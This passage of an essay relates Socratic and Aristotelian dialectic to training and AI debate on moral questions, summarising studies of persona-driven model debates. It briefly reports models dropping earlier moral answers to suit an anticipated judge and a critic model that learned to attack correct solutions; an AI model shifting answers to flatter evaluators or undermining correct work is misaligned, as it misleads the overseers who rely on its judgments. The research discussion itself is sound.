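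Vlastos's repair begins from a remark at 474b, where Socrates says that Polus and everyone else already believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus denies this. Vlastos took Socrates to assume that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that entail its falsity. On this assumption, Polus could sincerely reject Socrates' view and still hold other beliefs that entail it.

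This assumption guarantees that a refutation from true premises is available, but not that Socrates has found it. Vlastos therefore added a second assumption, that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent, because years of argument had not exposed a contradiction. If one of them were false, he would also hold true beliefs that contradicted it. Since his beliefs are consistent, they must all be true.

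The inference is valid, but both assumptions are doubtful. Socrates' opponents may have failed to find a contradiction because they were poor at looking. The claim that anyone with a false moral belief also holds true ones that contradict it seems to rest on the people Socrates happened to meet. Plato later explained it in the *Meno* by proposing that the soul learned the truth before birth, but few readers now accept this. An Athenian slave-owner who praised a slave's courage and good sense may have held beliefs that counted against slavery, but one who had never thought about his slaves may have held none.

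Hugh Benson, another scholar of Socrates, argued that the elenchus can only test whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Socrates' question to Polus about proof is evidence against this as a reading of the *Gorgias*, but Benson may still be right about what the method achieves. Socrates later says that arguments of iron and adamant hold his conclusions in place, but then adds that he does not know whether they are true (508e–509a). In *Reading Plato's Gorgias*, the blogger raisingdust complains that Plato never establishes a conclusion that would convince everyone who understood the argument. That is a very high standard outside mathematics, and a method that does not meet it can still be useful for ruling out combinations of beliefs.

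### What Polus was ashamed to say

Callicles has a simpler explanation for Polus's defeat (482c–483a). Polus had mocked Gorgias for claiming, out of shame, that he taught his pupils justice. Callicles says Polus then made the same mistake by admitting that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it. In Callicles' view, that is true only by convention, while by nature suffering wrong is both worse and more shameful. He accuses Socrates of switching between the two: when someone speaks of convention, Socrates questions him as if he meant nature.

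Callicles adds that the weak majority invented conventional justice to frighten the strong, and cites the animal world and Xerxes' invasion of Greece as evidence that nature favours the stronger. These examples show that the strong often take what they want, not that they are right to. Callicles' complaint about Polus does not depend on this theory. If Polus said "fouler" because he was embarrassed to say otherwise in front of an audience, he was not the honest witness that Socrates wanted. The refutation would then have shown a conflict between his opinions and what he was willing to say in public.

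Wallace, in *Seeking Justice in Plato's Gorgias*, argues that Socrates also uses shame. Socrates praises Callicles for not being bashful, then follows Callicles' claim that pleasure is the good until it seems to recommend the life of a catamite, and uses Callicles' embarrassment to discredit the claim. Wallace also finds Socrates deliberately vague. Socrates says we should help our enemies escape punishment, provided they have wronged someone other than us, but he never says what their victims should do. Wallace thinks this keeps Socrates' listeners from picturing themselves as the victims. This second example is weaker, since Lamb takes the proviso as a joke.

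The dispute about shame is hard to settle because embarrassment has more than one cause. A man may blush at a conclusion because he knows what his friends will think, or because he believes it is wrong, in which case the blush reveals one of the hidden true beliefs that Vlastos needed. Training on approval creates the same uncertainty about a language model. A model's refusal to say that a doctor may lie could reflect a stable set of moral opinions, or only what past judges disliked.

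### Knowledge, goodwill and frankness

Socrates replies to Callicles that anyone testing whether a soul lives rightly must have "knowledge, goodwill, and frankness" (487a, in Plato). He says many people cannot test him because they are not wise, while others are wise but do not care enough about him to tell him the truth. He calls Gorgias and Polus wise and friendly, but so bashful that each contradicted himself in public on the most important questions.

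Socrates says that Callicles has all three qualities. Callicles is well educated. He has just advised Socrates not to spend too long on philosophy, and Socrates once overheard him and three close friends giving each other the same advice, so it must be sincere. His speech about nature and convention was also frank. Socrates concludes that anything the two of them agree on will be true and need no further test.

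The praise is probably at least partly ironic, but the conditions make sense. Each removes a reason two people might agree on something false: the tester might have missed the mistake, not cared enough to mention it, or been too embarrassed to. Agreement could still come from a shared error, so Socrates' claim that agreement would establish the truth needs something like Vlastos's first assumption.

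Callicles does not stay frank either. He insists that pleasure and the good are the same partly to avoid contradicting himself (495a), and later claims that he was only joking (499b). He keeps answering to please Gorgias, then refuses, so Socrates has to answer his own questions. Near the end he says that Socrates seems to be right, but that he is not quite persuaded (513c). Frankness depends on the situation as well as the person, and someone losing an argument in front of an audience has reasons to abandon it.

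Debaters in a zero-sum game have no reason to show each other goodwill. Carro, Mester and colleagues found that models often abandoned their earlier moral answers after reading a description of a judge who would disagree, so debaters may not be frank either. The disagreement-resolution method of Jiang and colleagues is closer to what Socrates describes because its experts can change their minds, but it assumes that they are honest.

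### Accepted opinions

Aristotle's substitute is less demanding. Dialectic starts from accepted opinions, or endoxa, which he defines in the *Topics* (100b) as those accepted by everyone, by most people, or by all, most or the most famous of the wise. He contrasts this with contentious reasoning, which starts from opinions that only seem to be accepted, or only seems to reach its conclusion. "Everyone knows that patients can't cope with bad news" would be a contentious premise if most patients would say they want to know.

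Aristotle says dialectic is useful for mental exercise, conversation with ordinary people, and the philosophical sciences (*Topics* I.2). In conversation, knowing what people think lets a speaker argue with them from their own beliefs, as Socrates did with Polus. But Socrates needed only what Polus believed, while Aristotle also gives weight to premises because other people accept them. Aristotle trusted such opinions partly because he thought people are naturally inclined toward the truth.

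Aristotle also limits how precise conclusions in ethics can be. In Cleveland State University's *Book 1*, an online translation of the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that noble and just actions vary so much that they seem to exist only by convention (1094b). Even good things such as wealth and courage have destroyed some people. Conclusions in ethics therefore hold only for the most part. An educated person accepts this imprecision, just as he would not demand a proof from an orator or accept a merely plausible argument from a mathematician. Aristotle adds that young people are poor students of ethics because they lack experience and follow their feelings.

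When wording a question for debate, a developer should consider that a rule such as "Doctors should not lie to their patients" may be true for the most part but false in a particular patient's case. A judge who is 80% confident in the rule and a judge who is certain that it holds in 80% of cases would both report 80%, but they would mean different things by it. Only the first judge could revise that number by finding out whether the rule is true.

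Later in the *Ethics* (1145b), Aristotle says that we should handle conflicting opinions by setting them out, working through the difficulties, and trying to preserve all of the opinions, or failing that, most of them and the most authoritative. If the difficulties are resolved and the accepted opinions survive, that is proof enough. He applies this method to weakness of will. Most people think that a man can know what is best and do something else, while Socrates said that nobody does wrong knowingly. Aristotle replies that a man may have knowledge without using it, as a drunk can recite a philosopher's verses without understanding them. On this account, most people are right that the man has the knowledge, and Socrates is right that he is not fully using it when he acts.

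Unlike the elenchus, the method gives some guidance on which of several conflicting beliefs to drop, namely the one whose loss disturbs the fewest and least authoritative of the others. But it is limited by the opinions it starts from. In the *Politics*, Aristotle reports that some people considered slavery contrary to nature (1253b), but he still defended a form of it.

### What a developer could reward

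A training signal has to be something a developer can compute for thousands of answers, and consistency meets this requirement best. A developer could ask a model whether a doctor may lie to a frightened patient, then whether a lawyer may lie to a frightened client about the risk of prison, and lower its reward if it gave different answers and could not name a relevant difference between the cases. In a debate, one side could win by showing that the other had contradicted itself. The judge would then mostly be checking logic, which is a kind of outside check, although deciding whether a difference is relevant still takes moral judgment.

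Consistency alone would reward bad answers as well as good ones. An answer can avoid contradiction by committing to nothing. A model that always answered that anyone may lie to anyone would also be consistent. And as Vlastos's problem shows, a model can remove a contradiction by dropping the true belief. Penalizing inconsistency therefore works better than making consistency the main reward.

Accepted opinions can supply a partial answer key for questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a doctor may lie to sell a patient an unnecessary operation. A developer could include such questions among the debates and count how often a skilled debater persuades the judge to give the wrong verdict. However, this would test the judge only on questions where the judge needs the least help. Using majority opinion as the reward on disputed questions would be worse, because it would train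 the model to repeat the majority's errors along with its good sense.

Socrates' conditions of knowledge, frankness and goodwill work better for choosing testers than for scoring answers. A developer can check knowledge with factual questions, and frankness by seeing whether a model gives the same moral answer to audiences with different views. Goodwill is harder to secure by instruction. Kenton and colleagues found that their "Honest Broker" critic learned to attack correct solutions.

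### AI debates over dilemmas

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers who have run moral debates between AI models have measured persuasion or agreement. Carro, Mester and colleagues recorded which side convinced a judge model. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used no judge and studied how a model's assigned character changes its moral opinions and its success in persuading another model.

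The researchers took 131 dilemmas about relationships from a collection of posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They chose only cases on which human readers had disagreed strongly. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B were each given 500 personas that combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality trait. Each persona rated the blame from 1 (the poster is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are). Pairs of personas that disagreed then argued for up to five rounds, stopping early if their ratings converged.

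The main measures were how often and how quickly a pair reached consensus, and how often an agent's final answer in those cases matched its first. Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right ones most. Authoritarian personas argued longer and agreed less often than libertarian ones. Personas low in openness or agreeableness more often kept their initial opinion.

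These findings do not show who was right. An agent that keeps its opinion may be perceptive or stubborn, and one that changes it may have heard a good argument or be playing an agreeable character. Liu and colleagues found that three of the four models blamed the author more than human readers did, but the human average was 3 because the researchers had picked cases that split readers. An average of 3 can mean that half the readers blamed the author and half blamed the others, so it is not a correct answer against which to judge the models.

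The ratings also depended on whose side the model took. For 100 personas, the researchers compared the usual instructions with instructions to imagine being one of the people in the quarrel.

| Whom the model imagined being | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, judging from outside | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| The author | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The author's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

When they took a side, both models shifted the blame to the other party, as people often do. Even reversing the order in which the instructions listed the two actions raised Llama's average from 2.71 to 3.05, or from blaming the author to roughly neutral. GPT-4o's average fell only from 2.72 to 2.59. The order in which the two agents spoke made no significant difference.

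Liu and colleagues also had a language model score each speech for Aristotle's three kinds of proof. They describe a shift towards more reasoned argument, since the scores for emotional appeal fell most over the course of a debate. But the scores for logic also fell, though by less, so the speeches may simply have grown weaker. The agents' confidence, measured by the probability they gave their chosen rating, usually rose by the end of a debate. Even agents that had changed their minds were typically surer of their new opinion than they had been of their old one.
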